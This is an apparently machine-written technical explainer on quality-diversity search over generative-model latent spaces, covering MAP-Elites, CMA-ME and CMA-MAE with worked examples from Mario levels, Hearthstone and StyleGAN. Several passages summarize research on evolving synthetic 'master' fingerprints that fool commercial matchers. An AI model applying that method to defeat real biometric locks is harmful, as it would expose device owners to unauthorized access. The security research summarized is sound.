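# Quality-diversity search over the latent spaces of generative models

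## What quality-diversity search over a latent space is

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimization methods that return many good solutions to a problem instead of one. The user supplies a score to maximize and a few properties that should vary among the solutions, and the search looks for the best solution at each combination of those properties. With a generative model, the search runs over the model's input numbers and produces an organized collection of images, game levels or test scenarios. Researchers use these collections to give designers options and to find inputs on which classifiers, robots and language models fail.

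### Generators and latent vectors

A generator is a trained model that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an output. The space of all such lists is the latent space. In *Evolving Mario Levels in the Latent Space*, Volz, Schrum and colleagues (2018) built a small generator for the video game Super Mario Bros. that turns 32 numbers into a scene 28 tiles wide and 14 tiles high. Each tile has one of ten types, such as ground, empty space, an enemy or a piece of pipe. For every position, the network computes a value for each type, and the type with the highest value goes into the scene.

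The network is a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN is trained as a pair of networks, a generator that turns random vectors into scenes and a discriminator that learns to tell those scenes from real ones. Training adjusts the generator's weights so that the discriminator classifies its scenes as real, and the discriminator is no longer needed afterwards. Volz and colleagues trained their GAN on only 173 scenes, cut from a single level by sliding a window along it one tile at a time.

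A grid of 392 tiles with ten possible types allows 10³⁹² scenes, nearly all of them jumbled tiles. The generator reduces the search to 32 dimensions, where most points produce scenes that look more or less like Mario. Nearby points also produce similar scenes. When Volz and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.3 to each number in one vector, the new scenes varied but still resembled the original. Any method that improves solutions by small changes depends on this similarity.

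The latent space has no control for the number of enemies or the width of a gap. According to *DeepMasterPrints* (Bontrager, Roy and colleagues, 2017), latent variables get their name because people can understand their effect only by looking at the output, and the variables also interact, so adjusting them one at a time does not work well. The user study *GANSlider* (2022) gave each variable a slider and found that control can already become challenging with up to ten sliders. *LatentGandr* (2026) puts the latent space of StyleGAN2, a well-known image generator, at 512 dimensions or more. Most test users liked a tool for breeding and editing Mario and Zelda levels by hand, but the paper that presents it, *Interactive Evolution and Exploration Within Latent Level-Design Space of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020), still calls such spaces "inscrutable".

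### Evolving one best output

A program can also do the steering if it can compute the desired property. Latent variable evolution is an evolutionary search of a latent space for outputs that maximize a single numerical objective. Bontrager and colleagues introduced it as an attack on fingerprint readers. Phone sensors are small and capture only part of a fingerprint, so a phone stores several partial prints of each finger and accepts a reading that matches any of them. The attack searches for one synthetic partial print that matches the prints of as many people as possible.

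Bontrager and colleagues trained a GAN with 100 latent variables on real fingerprints and searched its latent space with CMA-ES, the Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy. CMA-ES draws a batch of vectors from a multivariate normal distribution, ranks them by score, and moves and reshapes the distribution towards the best ones, keeping track of which variables vary together among them. To score a vector, they turned it into an image, submitted the image to a commercial matcher called VeriFinger, and counted the people for whom at least one of twelve stored partial prints matched. CMA-ES suited this task because it needs only the scores, and here the count has no gradient and the matcher's decision process is hidden.

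Each print took three days of search. In the most realistic setting, the matcher's false match rate, the probability that it wrongly accepts a pair of prints from different people, was 0.1%. At that setting, one evolved print matched 81 of 360 test subjects (22.5%), whose prints were not used in the search. Twelve independent comparisons at a 0.1% false match rate would produce a match for about 1.2% of people. Some of the evolved vectors had an average value more than three standard deviations from the distribution used in training, and their images were visibly distorted. Fingerprint software still found around 20 minutiae, the ridge endings and forks that many matchers compare, in each image.

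Volz and colleagues applied the method to Mario levels. Their simplest objective was to minimize the difference between the fraction of ground tiles in a scene and a target fraction, and CMA-ES reliably reached every target except 20%. Another objective used the A* agent that had won a 2009 Mario competition to play each scene. The score depended on the fraction completed if the agent failed to finish, and increased with the number of jumps if it finished, on the assumption that more jumps mean a harder level. Each search had at most 1,000 evaluations, and each evaluation took the average over ten plays because the number of jumps varied between plays.

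### What one objective leaves out

These objectives needed a lot of hand-tuning. To get scenes with a set amount of ground and many enemies, Volz and colleagues summed two terms, using a weight they found by trial and error. To get playable levels with few jumps, they had to add a 60-point penalty for every unfinished scene, because impassable scenes would otherwise have scored best. A designer who then wanted a slightly different level had to change the formula and start again.

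Often there is no formula to change, because a goal such as difficulty is hard to write down as an objective. Fontaine, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating Mario Scenes in the Latent Space of a Generative Adversarial Network*, observe that designers may not know exactly what they want but do have an idea of what should vary. A designer can easily choose among playable levels with different numbers of enemies once those levels exist.

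The omission matters in the fingerprint attack because a single print leaves most people unmatched, and real devices allow several attempts. Charity, Memon and colleagues (2022), in *Diversity and Novelty MasterPrints*, therefore evolved sets of up to ten prints. In one version, each new print earned credit only for people whom the earlier prints had missed. In the other, it earned credit for matching a set of people unlike the sets matched before. At a 0.1% false match rate, the two kinds of set matched 33.1% and 40.9% of test users respectively, compared with 17.9% for one conventionally evolved print and 6.8% for ten random ones. The single print had ten times as many generations to evolve as each print in a set, so search effort doesn't explain the gap, but extra attempts might explain some of it. A comparison with several independently evolved prints would be the most useful here. Charity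 and colleagues state that their sets also beat such prints, but they report no figures.

### The quality-diversity problem

Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, formally states the quality-diversity problem in a way that applies directly to latent vectors. The generator turns each latent vector z into an output, and a program, simulator or learned model scores that output to give the objective value f(z). Each of k other functions m₁, …, mₖ, called measures, computes a property in which outputs should differ. Many papers call these functions behaviour characteristics or descriptors. The ideal result contains, for every attainable combination of measure values s, a vector z with m(z) = s and f(z) as high as possible.

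Measures are usually continuous, so the ideal result would be infinitely large. The common remedy is to divide the space of measure values into M cells and keep one output per cell. The grid with its contents is the archive, and the best output found for a cell is that cell's elite. If zᵢ is the elite of cell i, the aim becomes

J = Σ f(zᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, M,

with J as large as possible. An empty cell counts as zero, a convention from Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*. It makes sense only if f is never negative, because otherwise filling a cell could lower the total. Fontaine and colleagues named the application to generators latent space illumination.

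The search can't simply go to each cell and optimize there, because nobody knows which latent vectors lead to which cell before running the generator and measuring the output. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, make this point about robot designs. Many blueprints give a robot of the same height and weight, and one has to build or simulate the robot to learn what they are. Random sampling also reaches few cells, because measures tend to cluster. For instance, if the measure is the average distance between objects in a room, nearly all random rooms are close to the mean. Spreading the latent vectors apart doesn't help much either, since very different vectors can give outputs with the same measures.

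Quality-diversity algorithms instead try to solve all the cells together. In *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020) call the idea that this works better than solving them separately the field's central hypothesis. Good solutions for neighbouring cells are probably similar, so an elite in one cell is a reasonable starting point for the next, and a candidate that falls outside its intended cell may be useful in another.

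### Coverage and QD-score

Two numbers summarize an archive. Coverage is the share of cells that hold an output, and the QD-score is the sum J of the objective values of all elites. Suppose a search for Mario scenes uses the fraction of the scene that an agent completes as its objective, with the number of enemies and the number of raised tiles as measures, and that it has produced this 3 by 3 archive:

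| | Few raised tiles | Some | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 enemies | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3–5 enemies | 1.0 | 0.6 | empty |
| 6 or more enemies | 0.5 | empty | empty |

Six of the nine cells hold a scene, so coverage is 6/9, or 67%. The QD-score is 1.0 + 1.0 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 4.9, out of a possible 9. A new scene with four enemies, some raised tiles and a score of 0.9 would replace the scene that scored 0.6, raising the QD-score to 5.2 without changing coverage. Adding a scene that scores only 0.2 to an empty cell would then raise coverage to 78% and the QD-score to 5.4. A search that returned only its best scene would have a coverage of 11% and a QD-score of 1.0.

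The QD-score combines the number of filled cells with the quality of their elites, so a higher score may not show which of them improved. Nine scenes that each score about 0.54 would also add up to 4.9, with full coverage but no level that the agent can finish. Something similar happened in an experiment by Pugh, Soros and Stanley, who evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze and sorted them into 1,024 cells by the directions the robots faced. In one run, the algorithm MAP-Elites filled every cell but reached a QD-score of only about 421,000 out of 1,024,000, because many of the elites drove around inside a dead end.

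Low coverage is also ambiguous. Mouret and Clune give two reasons for an empty cell: no solution with those properties exists, or the search failed to find it. In a latent space search, a solution exists only if some latent vector produces it. Someone with a level editor might easily build a scene with twenty enemies that the GAN cannot output, and Bontrager and colleagues acknowledge that their GAN models only part of the range of real fingerprints. The generator therefore limits coverage, and that limit is usually unknown.

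### How the aim differs from related kinds of search

Multi-objective optimization also returns a set of solutions, but it tries to maximize or minimize every quantity it considers. If it maximizes both playability and the number of enemies, it discards a level with two enemies when it finds an equally playable one with ten. Quality-diversity search can treat the number of enemies as a measure instead, and then it keeps both levels. The distinction depends partly on how the problem is formulated, though. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turns a quality-diversity problem into a multi-objective one by defining thousands of objectives, each of which rewards a high score near one target point in the space of measures.

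Novelty search has no objective and rewards a candidate for having measures far from those of candidates already seen. This can work better than pursuing the goal directly when the goal is deceptive, as in a maze where the corridor toward the exit is a dead end. Applied to Mario scenes, it would collect impassable ones as readily as playable ones. In their smallest maze, Pugh, Soros and Stanley ran novelty search over the same facing directions and an ordinary search for the exit, and both had among the lowest QD-scores.

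Many evolutionary algorithms maintain diversity to help find a single optimum, for example by raising mutation rates when progress stalls or by favouring unusual candidates. Mouret and Clune note that these still tend to settle early on one or a few good solutions. Pugh and Stanley (2016), in an abstract also titled *Quality Diversity*, write that methods that look for several local optima also tend to concentrate on the best-performing regions over time. Quality-diversity search instead treats all cells as equally important. The scene in the table that scores 0.5 is the worst in the archive, but it keeps its place because no better scene has six enemies and few raised tiles.

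### Errors in the scorer

All of this assumes that the score is accurate. When Volz and colleagues evolved levels for many jumps, one of the highest-scoring levels had broken tiles. This is a failure of validity, which means being a proper example of one's kind, and the objective did not measure it. Volz and colleagues also warn that the agent can get stuck under an overhang, which distorts the count of jumps. A level that scores well for this reason is a case of scorer exploitation, which is a high score that comes from an error in the scorer rather than from quality. Optimization tends to select such cases because, of two equally good outputs, the one whose score is raised by an error ranks higher.

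When the scorer is a learned model, such as an image classifier or a model that grades text, nobody can list its errors in advance, and finding them may be the purpose of the search. The fingerprint attack searches for such errors, since every stranger matched is a mistake by VeriFinger. A print evolved against VeriFinger also matched 3.6% of test subjects on another company's matcher at the same false match rate. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the print may contain patterns that are not specific to one system.

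Searching for diverse outputs may expose more kinds of error in the objective than searching for a single optimum. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) mentions imperfect objectives as one reason to want diverse solutions. A plausible mechanism is that a search for a single optimum tends to stay with whichever error raises the score most, while a quality-diversity search must also fill cells where that error may be unavailable. To score well in those cells, it has to find another error or an output of real quality.

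But the cells differ in measures the user chose, which may be unrelated to why the scorer fails. If one patch of texture fools a classifier whatever the object's colour and size, an archive over colour and size can fill up with that texture. Failures are distinct weaknesses only if they have different causes, so a hundred cells of failures may contain only one weakness. The prints of Charity and colleagues matched different people, but this doesn't establish that they exploited different flaws in the matcher. Repeated single-objective runs from different starting points might also find several weaknesses for the same effort. A fair test would give both approaches the same number of evaluations and count the distinct causes each finds, which neither coverage nor the QD-score measures.

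## Running the search without gradients: MAP-Elites, CMA-ME and CMA-MAE

Quality-diversity methods differ mainly in how they choose the next latent vector to try. MAP-Elites randomly changes vectors it has stored. The later methods CMA-ME and CMA-MAE use the results of earlier candidates to estimate which changes are likely to help. All three need only the score and the measures of each output, so they also work when the scorer is a game engine or a commercial product with hidden internals.

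### MAP-Elites

The name stands for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. In a latent space, the default version that Mouret and Clune describe works like this:

1. Draw some random latent vectors, run the generator on each, and compute the score and measures of each output.
2. Put each vector in the cell that matches its measures. If several belong in the same cell, keep the one with the highest score.
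3. Pick an occupied cell at random, with equal probability for every occupied cell, and copy its vector z.
4. Perturb the copy: z′ = z + σN(0, I). Here N(0, I) is a list of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one per coordinate, and σ is the step size.
5. Run the generator on z′ and find the cell for its output. Store z′ there if the cell is empty or if z′ scores higher than the current elite. Otherwise discard it.
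6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out.

The new vector is compared only with the elite in its own cell, which may be far from its parent's. For example, a small change to a Mario scene with five enemies may produce one with six. If the archive has no scene with six enemies yet, the new scene enters even if an agent can complete only half of it, and later changes can improve it. The original scene keeps its place in the archive.

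Step 3 also ignores quality, so an elite that scores 0.5 produces as many offspring as one that scores 1.0. A poor elite may be the best starting point for a neighbouring cell, or for a better solution somewhere else, though this approach would be wasteful in a search for one optimum. Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 test of this by Nguyen and colleagues, in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than separate searches aimed at one cell each.

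The search can stop after a fixed number of evaluations, or when coverage or the average score reaches a target. Mouret and Clune also made a hierarchical version that starts with large cells and subdivides them as the search goes on, so that it explores broadly before it refines.

### The line operator

The noise in step 4 has the same expected size in every direction. Nikolaidis points out that this treats every direction as equally promising, which is rarely true. For instance, if one region of the archive is already full of good outputs, steps towards empty cells are worth more than steps back into that region.

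The line operator, which Vassiliades and Mouret proposed in 2018, takes a better direction from the archive itself. It picks two elites, zᵢ and zⱼ, and adds a random step along the line through them. Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2023), in *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing*, give the formula as

z′ = zᵢ + σ₁N(0, I) + σ₂N(0, 1)(zᵢ − zⱼ).

The first random term is ordinary noise. The second is a single random number that multiplies the difference between the two elites. Suppose zᵢ = (1.0, 2.0), zⱼ = (0.6, 1.0), σ₂ = 0.2 and the random number is 1.5. The difference is (0.4, 1.0), so this term shifts zᵢ by 0.3 × (0.4, 1.0) = (0.12, 0.30), away from zⱼ. A negative number would have shifted it towards zⱼ. Steps are longer when the two elites are farther apart.

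The line operator relies on similarities among the elites. According to the elite hypervolume hypothesis, the best solutions for all the cells form one connected region of the search space, although their measures differ. If every playable Mario scene needs certain coordinates near certain values, any two elites will differ little in those coordinates, so the operator barely changes them and mostly varies the others. If the elites instead form separate clusters, a line between two clusters may cross a region of bad outputs, and the operator loses much of its advantage.

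The line operator needs no extra evaluations, because the second elite is already in the archive. On a 100-dimensional benchmark, Fontaine and Nikolaidis measured coverage of 60.4% with the line operator and 50.8% with ordinary noise. The gain was smaller in the latent space of StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces, where coverage rose from 19.4% to 21.1%.

### From CMA-ES to CMA-ME

CMA-ES, the optimizer used to evolve the fingerprints and Mario levels, learns its search directions from the candidates. After each batch, it sets the mean of its normal distribution to a weighted average of the best vectors, giving higher-ranked vectors more weight. It also updates the covariance matrix, which describes how the coordinates vary together, to make steps like the successful ones more likely. For example, if the best vectors tend to have a higher first coordinate and a lower second one, the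 next batch will contain more such vectors.

CMA-ES also keeps a record of the mean's recent movements, called the evolution path. This works somewhat like momentum, so when the mean keeps moving in one direction, the search speeds up in that direction. The update uses only the ranking of the candidates, so doubling every score or adding a constant to all of them has no effect.

CMA-ES therefore learns quickly but converges on one solution. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (Fontaine, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2019) introduced CMA-ME, which combines CMA-ES with the archive of MAP-Elites. CMA-ME runs several modified copies of CMA-ES, called emitters, which take turns proposing candidates for one shared archive under the usual insertion rule. Each emitter adapts its own mean and covariance matrix according to how its candidates changed the archive.

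The improvement emitter, the most widely used kind, ignores candidates that failed to enter the archive and ranks the rest. Candidates that filled an empty cell come first, ordered by score, followed by those that replaced an elite, ordered by how much they improved on it.

The small archive from the previous section shows the difference from CMA-ES. It sorts Mario scenes by enemies and raised tiles, and the score is the fraction of the scene that an agent completes. Suppose an emitter proposes four scenes:

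| Scene | Its cell | Score | Current elite's score | Improvement | CMA-ES rank | CMA-ME rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0–2 enemies, few raised tiles | 0.95 | 1.0 | none | 1 | ignored |
| B | 3–5 enemies, some raised tiles | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 3–5 enemies, many raised tiles | 0.20 | empty | new cell | 4 | 1 |
| D | 6 or more enemies, few raised tiles | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 3 | 3 |

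CMA-ES would move towards A and B. The improvement emitter ignores A because the archive already holds a better scene of that kind. It gives the most weight to C, the worst scene in the batch. The batch raises coverage from six cells to seven and the QD-score from 4.9 to 5.5.

Nikolaidis explains CMA-ME as a search for the largest increase in the QD-score. If an empty cell counts as zero, a candidate's improvement is the amount it adds to the QD-score. B should then rank above C, because it adds 0.30 and C adds 0.20. Ranking new cells first favours coverage over the QD-score and can draw an emitter away from good regions too early.

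An emitter restarts when no candidate in a batch improves the archive. It picks a random elite as the new mean and resets the covariance matrix. Restarts let CMA-ME leave an exhausted region, and they work better as the archive fills because there are more elites to start from.

Fontaine and colleagues tried two other kinds of emitter. A random-direction emitter picks a direction in the space of measures, such as "more enemies and fewer raised tiles", and ranks candidates by how far they moved in that direction, regardless of score. It restarts under the same condition, with a new direction. An optimizing emitter ranks by score, like ordinary CMA-ES, except that it restarts from a random elite.

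### Why random sampling misses the edges

The main benchmark for these algorithms is difficult because its measures add up many coordinates, so random samples cluster near the middle of each measure's range. Suppose a search space has 100 coordinates, each between −5.12 and 5.12, and the first measure is the sum of the first 50, which can range from −256 to 256. If the coordinates are picked uniformly at random, high and low values mostly cancel out. The sum has a standard deviation of √50 × 10.24/√12, or about 21, so about 95% of samples fall between −41 and 41, the middle 16% of the range.

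With a second measure that sums the other 50 coordinates, about 90% of samples land in under 3% of the grid's area. A sum of 200 is well below the maximum, but it is more than nine standard deviations from the centre, so no realistic number of random samples would reach it. The problem gets worse as dimensions are added. With 10 coordinates per measure, one standard deviation is 18% of the distance from the centre to the edge, and with 50 it is only 8%. The average of uniform random numbers follows a Bates distribution, which narrows as more numbers are averaged.

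MAP-Elites does better than random sampling because it can start from an elite that is already off-centre. But the change it makes to each measure is also a sum of independent random numbers. With a step size of 0.5, a typical mutation changes each measure by about 3.5 on a scale 512 wide, and is as likely to go inwards as outwards. An emitter can adapt to raise all 50 coordinates together. Once a few candidates with higher sums land in new cells, the mean moves in that direction and the next batch goes further.

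The benchmark also limits each coordinate's contribution, because an algorithm could otherwise reach any sum by making one coordinate enormous. A coordinate x outside the allowed range contributes only 5.12/x, so a value of 10.24 adds just 0.5. An algorithm can therefore reach a corner of the grid only by bringing every coordinate close to its limit without exceeding it.

The same clustering can appear without any explicit sum. Fontaine and colleagues had trouble varying the average length of a card game, even though game length is almost certainly not a linear function of a player's network weights.

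### Two tests of CMA-ME

For the objective, Fontaine and colleagues first used the sphere function, which falls with the squared distance from one best point. They rescaled it so that the best possible score was 100. In 100 dimensions, the results were:

| Algorithm | Best score | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 99.93 | 6.96% | 58,128 |
| MAP-Elites | 95.25 | 15.60% | 133,547 |
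| CMA-ME, improvement emitters | 98.73 | 20.86% | 190,230 |
| CMA-ME, random-direction emitters | 98.21 | 28.28% | 234,482 |
| CMA-ME, optimizing emitters | 99.84 | 3.20% | 30,933 |

CMA-ES had the best single score, as expected on a function with a single peak and no traps, but it filled few cells because it went almost straight to the peak. Random-direction emitters filled the most cells, but the elites found by improvement emitters scored about 10% higher on average. In 20 dimensions, both types of emitter covered around 60% of the cells, while MAP-Elites covered 40%. The improvement emitters had a higher QD-score than the random-direction emitters there.

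Fontaine and colleagues designed this benchmark to expose a weakness of MAP-Elites, so the size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to other problems. They tuned MAP-Elites by trying 101 step sizes and keeping the one with the best coverage, and they left CMA-ME untuned. However, the coverage they quote for that step size matches the 20-dimensional result, so the step size may not have been the best choice in 100 dimensions. They also don't say how many times they repeated each run.

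Fontaine and colleagues ran their second test on Hearthstone, a two-player strategy card game. Each candidate was a list of 104 weights for a small neural network that rated game positions, and a program used those ratings to choose its moves. To evaluate each candidate, the program played 200 games against a set of strong opponents. The objective was the average difference in health between the players at the end of a game, a smoother signal than wins and losses. The measures were the average number of cards in hand and the average number of turns. They ran each algorithm five times, with 50,000 candidates per run, and each run took 12 hours on a 500-processor cluster.

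| Algorithm | Best win rate | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 43.4% | 16.49% | 15,275 |
| MAP-Elites | 48.6% | 21.23% | 30,122 |
| CMA-ME, improvement emitters | 64.1% | 28.87% | 63,396 |

CMA-ME also found the best single player here, by more than 15 percentage points. CMA-ES converged quickly, but MAP-Elites overtook it later in the run. Fontaine and colleagues suggest that CMA-ES, by following the score, settled on aggressive play because it wins a few games early on, although learning to control the board would eventually have won more games. An archive sorted by game length keeps the slower strategies while they are still weak.

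Together, the two tests suggest that diversity helps find a single best solution when the objective has traps of this kind, and slows the search when it doesn't. However, this evidence comes from only one game with one deck, and CMA-ES might have done better with more restarts, which can also get a search out of a trap.

### Three faults of CMA-ME

Later work found that CMA-ME does badly in some conditions. When Fontaine and Nikolaidis repeated the 100-dimensional sphere test on a 100 by 100 grid, CMA-ME covered 42.8% of the cells and MAP-Elites covered 50.8%. They report that CMA-ME's earlier win was on a 500 by 500 grid. Their version of CMA-ME also used simpler selection and restart rules than the original, to allow a cleaner comparison of the ranking methods, so the grid may not explain the whole reversal. They identify three faults in CMA-ME.

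CMA-ME can stop optimizing the objective too soon. Suppose an emitter finds an output that scores 99 in a cell where the elite scored 0.3. The improvement is 98.7, so the emitter moves towards that output. If it then finds an output that scores 100 in the same cell, the improvement is only 1, and the emitter will probably move away even though this output is the best so far. This does the most harm when the objective is hard to optimize and a good region needs many steps of refinement.

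CMA-ME also performs poorly when the objective is flat, meaning that all outputs in a region score the same. The first output in each cell improves the archive, but no later one can score higher. Once the emitter is surrounded by occupied cells, none of its candidates improves the archive, so there are no improvements to rank and the emitter keeps restarting. Flat objectives are common in practice; in the Mario example, every scene the agent finishes scores exactly 1.0.

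The third fault is poor performance on coarse grids. When there are few cells, each one fills and improves quickly, so what counts as an improvement changes from one batch to the next. CMA-ES adapts over many generations, and Fontaine and Nikolaidis think this is too slow to keep up with those changes.

### CMA-MAE

Fontaine and Nikolaidis repair all three with one change. In CMA-MAE, each cell has an acceptance threshold t, separate from the score of its elite. All thresholds start at a minimum value chosen by the user. A candidate with score f enters the cell if f is greater than t, and the threshold then moves part of the way towards f:

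t ← (1 − α)t + αf.

The archive learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The emitter ranks all its candidates together by f − t, their improvement over the threshold, whether or not they fall in new cells.

Suppose that α = 0.5, the threshold of a cell starts at 0, and the search finds five outputs in a row that each score 100 in that cell:

| Find | Threshold before | Improvement in CMA-MAE | Improvement in CMA-ME |
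|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 3 | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| 4 | 87.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 93.75 | 6.25 | 0 |

The cell loses all its value after the first find in CMA-ME, but in CMA-MAE its value declines gradually, so the emitter has time to refine what it found before moving on. The usual α is much lower than 0.5. With α = 0.01, the threshold gets halfway to 100 after 69 such finds.

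As a side effect, a worse output can replace a better one in a cell. After the first find in the table, the threshold is 50, so an output that scores 60 would replace the one that scored 100. CMA-MAE users should therefore keep a second archive under the ordinary rule, which keeps the best output found for each cell, and treat that archive as the result. Fontaine and Nikolaidis did this in their comparisons.

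When α is 0, the thresholds never move. Every improvement is then the score minus the same constant, so ranking solutions by improvement gives the same order as ranking them by score. Since CMA-ES uses only this order, CMA-MAE becomes CMA-ES with restarts from the archive.

**When α is 1**, an occupied cell's threshold always equals the score of its current elite, so the cell works exactly as in CMA-ME. For an empty cell, the improvement is the score minus the starting threshold. If that threshold is low enough, this improvement is larger than any possible in an occupied cell, so candidates that fill new cells come first and CMA-MAE ranks candidates as CMA-ME does. The two algorithms are equivalent only if they also use the same rules for selection and restarts.

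**On a flat objective**, with α strictly between 0 and 1, CMA-MAE moves towards the cells it has visited least. Suppose every output scores C and the thresholds start at t₀, below C. After k finds in a cell, the improvement still available there is

C − t = (C − t₀)(1 − α)ᵏ.

This improvement shrinks with every visit but never reaches zero, so a candidate in a less visited cell always ranks higher. With C = 100, t₀ = 0 and α = 0.01, the improvement is 90 after 10 visits to a cell and 37 after 100. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call this density descent. It gives the emitter a direction to follow when CMA-ME has none.

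They prove these three results, but the proof of density descent covers only an objective that is constant everywhere. For other objectives, they conjecture that something similar happens once the thresholds around a good solution have risen close to the best available scores. The search would first climb the objective like CMA-ES, then spread out evenly over the region where thresholds are already high, and then move into neighbouring cells. They also prove that a higher α never gives lower thresholds for the same sequence of candidates. Two real runs with different values of α would soon generate different candidates, so this result describes a tendency and doesn't guarantee how a run will go.

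The experimental results fit this explanation. The table shows coverage after 10,000 iterations, averaged over 20 runs for the first two tasks and five for the third. The plateau task is the sphere benchmark with a flat objective.

| Algorithm | Sphere | Plateau | StyleGAN faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | 50.8% | 47.1% | 19.4% |
| MAP-Elites with line operator | 60.4% | 52.2% | 21.1% |
| CMA-ME | 42.8% | 34.5% | 19.6% |
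| CMA-MAE | 83.3% | 79.3% | 25.1% |

Fontaine and Nikolaidis also varied α on the sphere. Coverage was 79% at 0.001, 83% at 0.01 and 76% at 0.1, so the exact value mattered little within this range. Coverage fell to 6% at 0 and to 43.5% at 1, close to the result for CMA-ME, as the theory predicts.

The advantage was smaller in the one test that involved a generator. The objective in that test was how well an image matched the text "A photo of Beyonce" according to CLIP, a model that rates the similarity of images and text, and the measures were based on two other texts. Coverage is a poor guide to the quality of these faces, because all the gradient-free algorithms drifted away from the latent vectors that StyleGAN had seen in training and filled their archives with poor images. CMA-MAE took longer to do so. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore restarted CMA-MAE after at most 50 iterations in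 the StyleGAN runs. CMA-ME did not have this rule, so the thresholds may not account for all of the difference.

### Choosing the settings

The Python library pyribs, from the laboratory behind CMA-ME, implements these algorithms with an archive, one or more emitters, and a scheduler that connects them. The user writes a loop that calls "ask" to get a batch of vectors, runs the generator, computes scores and measures, and passes the results back with "tell". The library's introductory example runs CMA-ME for 1,000 iterations, and its page on PyPI, the Python package index, gives the same settings. Two other published examples are a CMA-ME notebook for the library QDax and a CMA-MAE example on OptunaHub, a collection of add-ons for an optimization tool. The table compares the settings in these three examples with those Fontaine and Nikolaidis used for CMA-MAE.

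| Source and task | Dimensions | Emitters | Batch per emitter | Initial step size | Grid | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fontaine and Nikolaidis, sphere | 100 | 15 | 36 | 0.5 | 100 × 100 | 0.01 |
| Fontaine and Nikolaidis, StyleGAN | 512 | 1 | 36 | 0.02 | 200 × 200 | 0.1 |
| QDax, notebook | 100 | 15 | 36 | 0.5 | 500 × 500 | – |
| pyribs, example | 10 | 3 | default | 0.1 | 20 × 20 | – |
| OptunaHub, example | 2 | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 20 × 20 | 0.1 |

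**Number of evaluations and emitters.** It makes sense to decide the total number of evaluations first, because the emitters have to share them. With 10,000 evaluations, 15 emitters and batches of 36, each emitter can update its distribution only 18 times. In 100 dimensions a covariance matrix has 5,050 separate entries, far too many to estimate from 18 small batches. A single emitter would get 277 updates from the same number of evaluations. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used 15 emitters on the benchmarks that were fast to evaluate and one for StyleGAN, where 360,000 images took about two and a half hours on one graphics card. For a slow simulator, one to three emitters is a reasonable start.

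**Batch size.** A larger batch makes each ranking more reliable and is easier to parallelize, but it allows fewer updates for the same number of evaluations. In the experiments of Fontaine and colleagues, CMA-ES with batches of 500 ran out of generations on a 20-dimensional problem that it can usually solve. A batch size of about 36 is well tested. Larger batches are mainly worthwhile when many machines are available or scores are noisy. MAP-Elites has an advantage on a cluster because it can use each result as soon as it arrives. Fontaine and colleagues ran it that way on Hearthstone, whereas their CMA-ES and CMA-ME runs waited for each generation to finish.

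**Step size** matters most for MAP-Elites, which keeps the same value throughout. Its best value was 0.5 on the sphere benchmark and 0.05 on Hearthstone, so a few short trial runs are worthwhile. CMA-ME and CMA-MAE adapt their step size, but a bad starting value still wastes evaluations, and in a latent space a large one can take the search away from the vectors the generator was trained on. A simple check is to perturb a few vectors and see whether the outputs change visibly but still resemble the originals, as the Mario scenes did with noise of up to 0.3.

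**Grid resolution.** A search with 1,000 evaluations can't fill more than 1,000 cells, and it will fill far fewer if it is also to improve them. Across 25 grid sizes, Fontaine and Nikolaidis found that CMA-ME did worse on coarser grids and MAP-Elites on finer ones. The performance of CMA-MAE stayed about the same, provided that they adjusted α. Each cell of a finer grid receives fewer candidates, so its threshold has to rise faster with each one. If the new grid has r times as many cells, the matching value is

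α₂ = 1 − (1 − α₁)ʳ.

Going from 100 × 100 to 200 × 200 cells makes r = 4, so an α of 0.01 becomes 0.0394. The derivation assumes a flat objective and candidates spread evenly over the cells, so the formula is only a guide when those conditions don't hold. It also requires a good starting value of α₁, and the natural choice is 0.01 on a 100 × 100 grid.

**Starting threshold.** CMA-MAE rejects every candidate that scores below the starting threshold. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used 0 on the sphere benchmark and 55 for StyleGAN, with scores scaled so that 100 was the target. If the threshold is too high, the archive stays empty. If it is very low, empty cells look much more valuable than occupied ones, and the search behaves more like CMA-ME.

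CMA-ME and CMA-MAE become harder to run as the number of latent variables grows, because they store and decompose a covariance matrix. The matrix is easy to handle with the 32 variables of the Mario generator and still practical with 512. Fontaine and Nikolaidis left both algorithms out of a test on StyleGAN2 with 9,216 variables, where the matrix would have had 85 million entries. They did run MAP-Elites, which doesn't use a covariance matrix, but it covered only 4.5% of the cells, or 8.8% with the line operator. Pyribs includes variants of CMA-MAE that approximate the matrix for problems of this size.

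Older tutorials may not run on newer versions of pyribs. Version 0.5.0 replaced the separate classes for improvement, random-direction and optimizing emitters with a single class, EvolutionStrategyEmitter, according to a copy of the changelog on Safety CLI. A separate component, the ranker, now determines how the emitter orders its candidates. It is sensible to record the library version with the settings, and to repeat each search with several random seeds before comparing algorithms.

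## Choosing what to score and what to vary

The choice of measures can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In the Mario study that introduced latent space illumination, one set of measures let the best algorithm fill nearly twice as many cells as random sampling. With the same generator and objective but another set of measures, no algorithm did much better than random sampling.

### A complete run on Mario scenes

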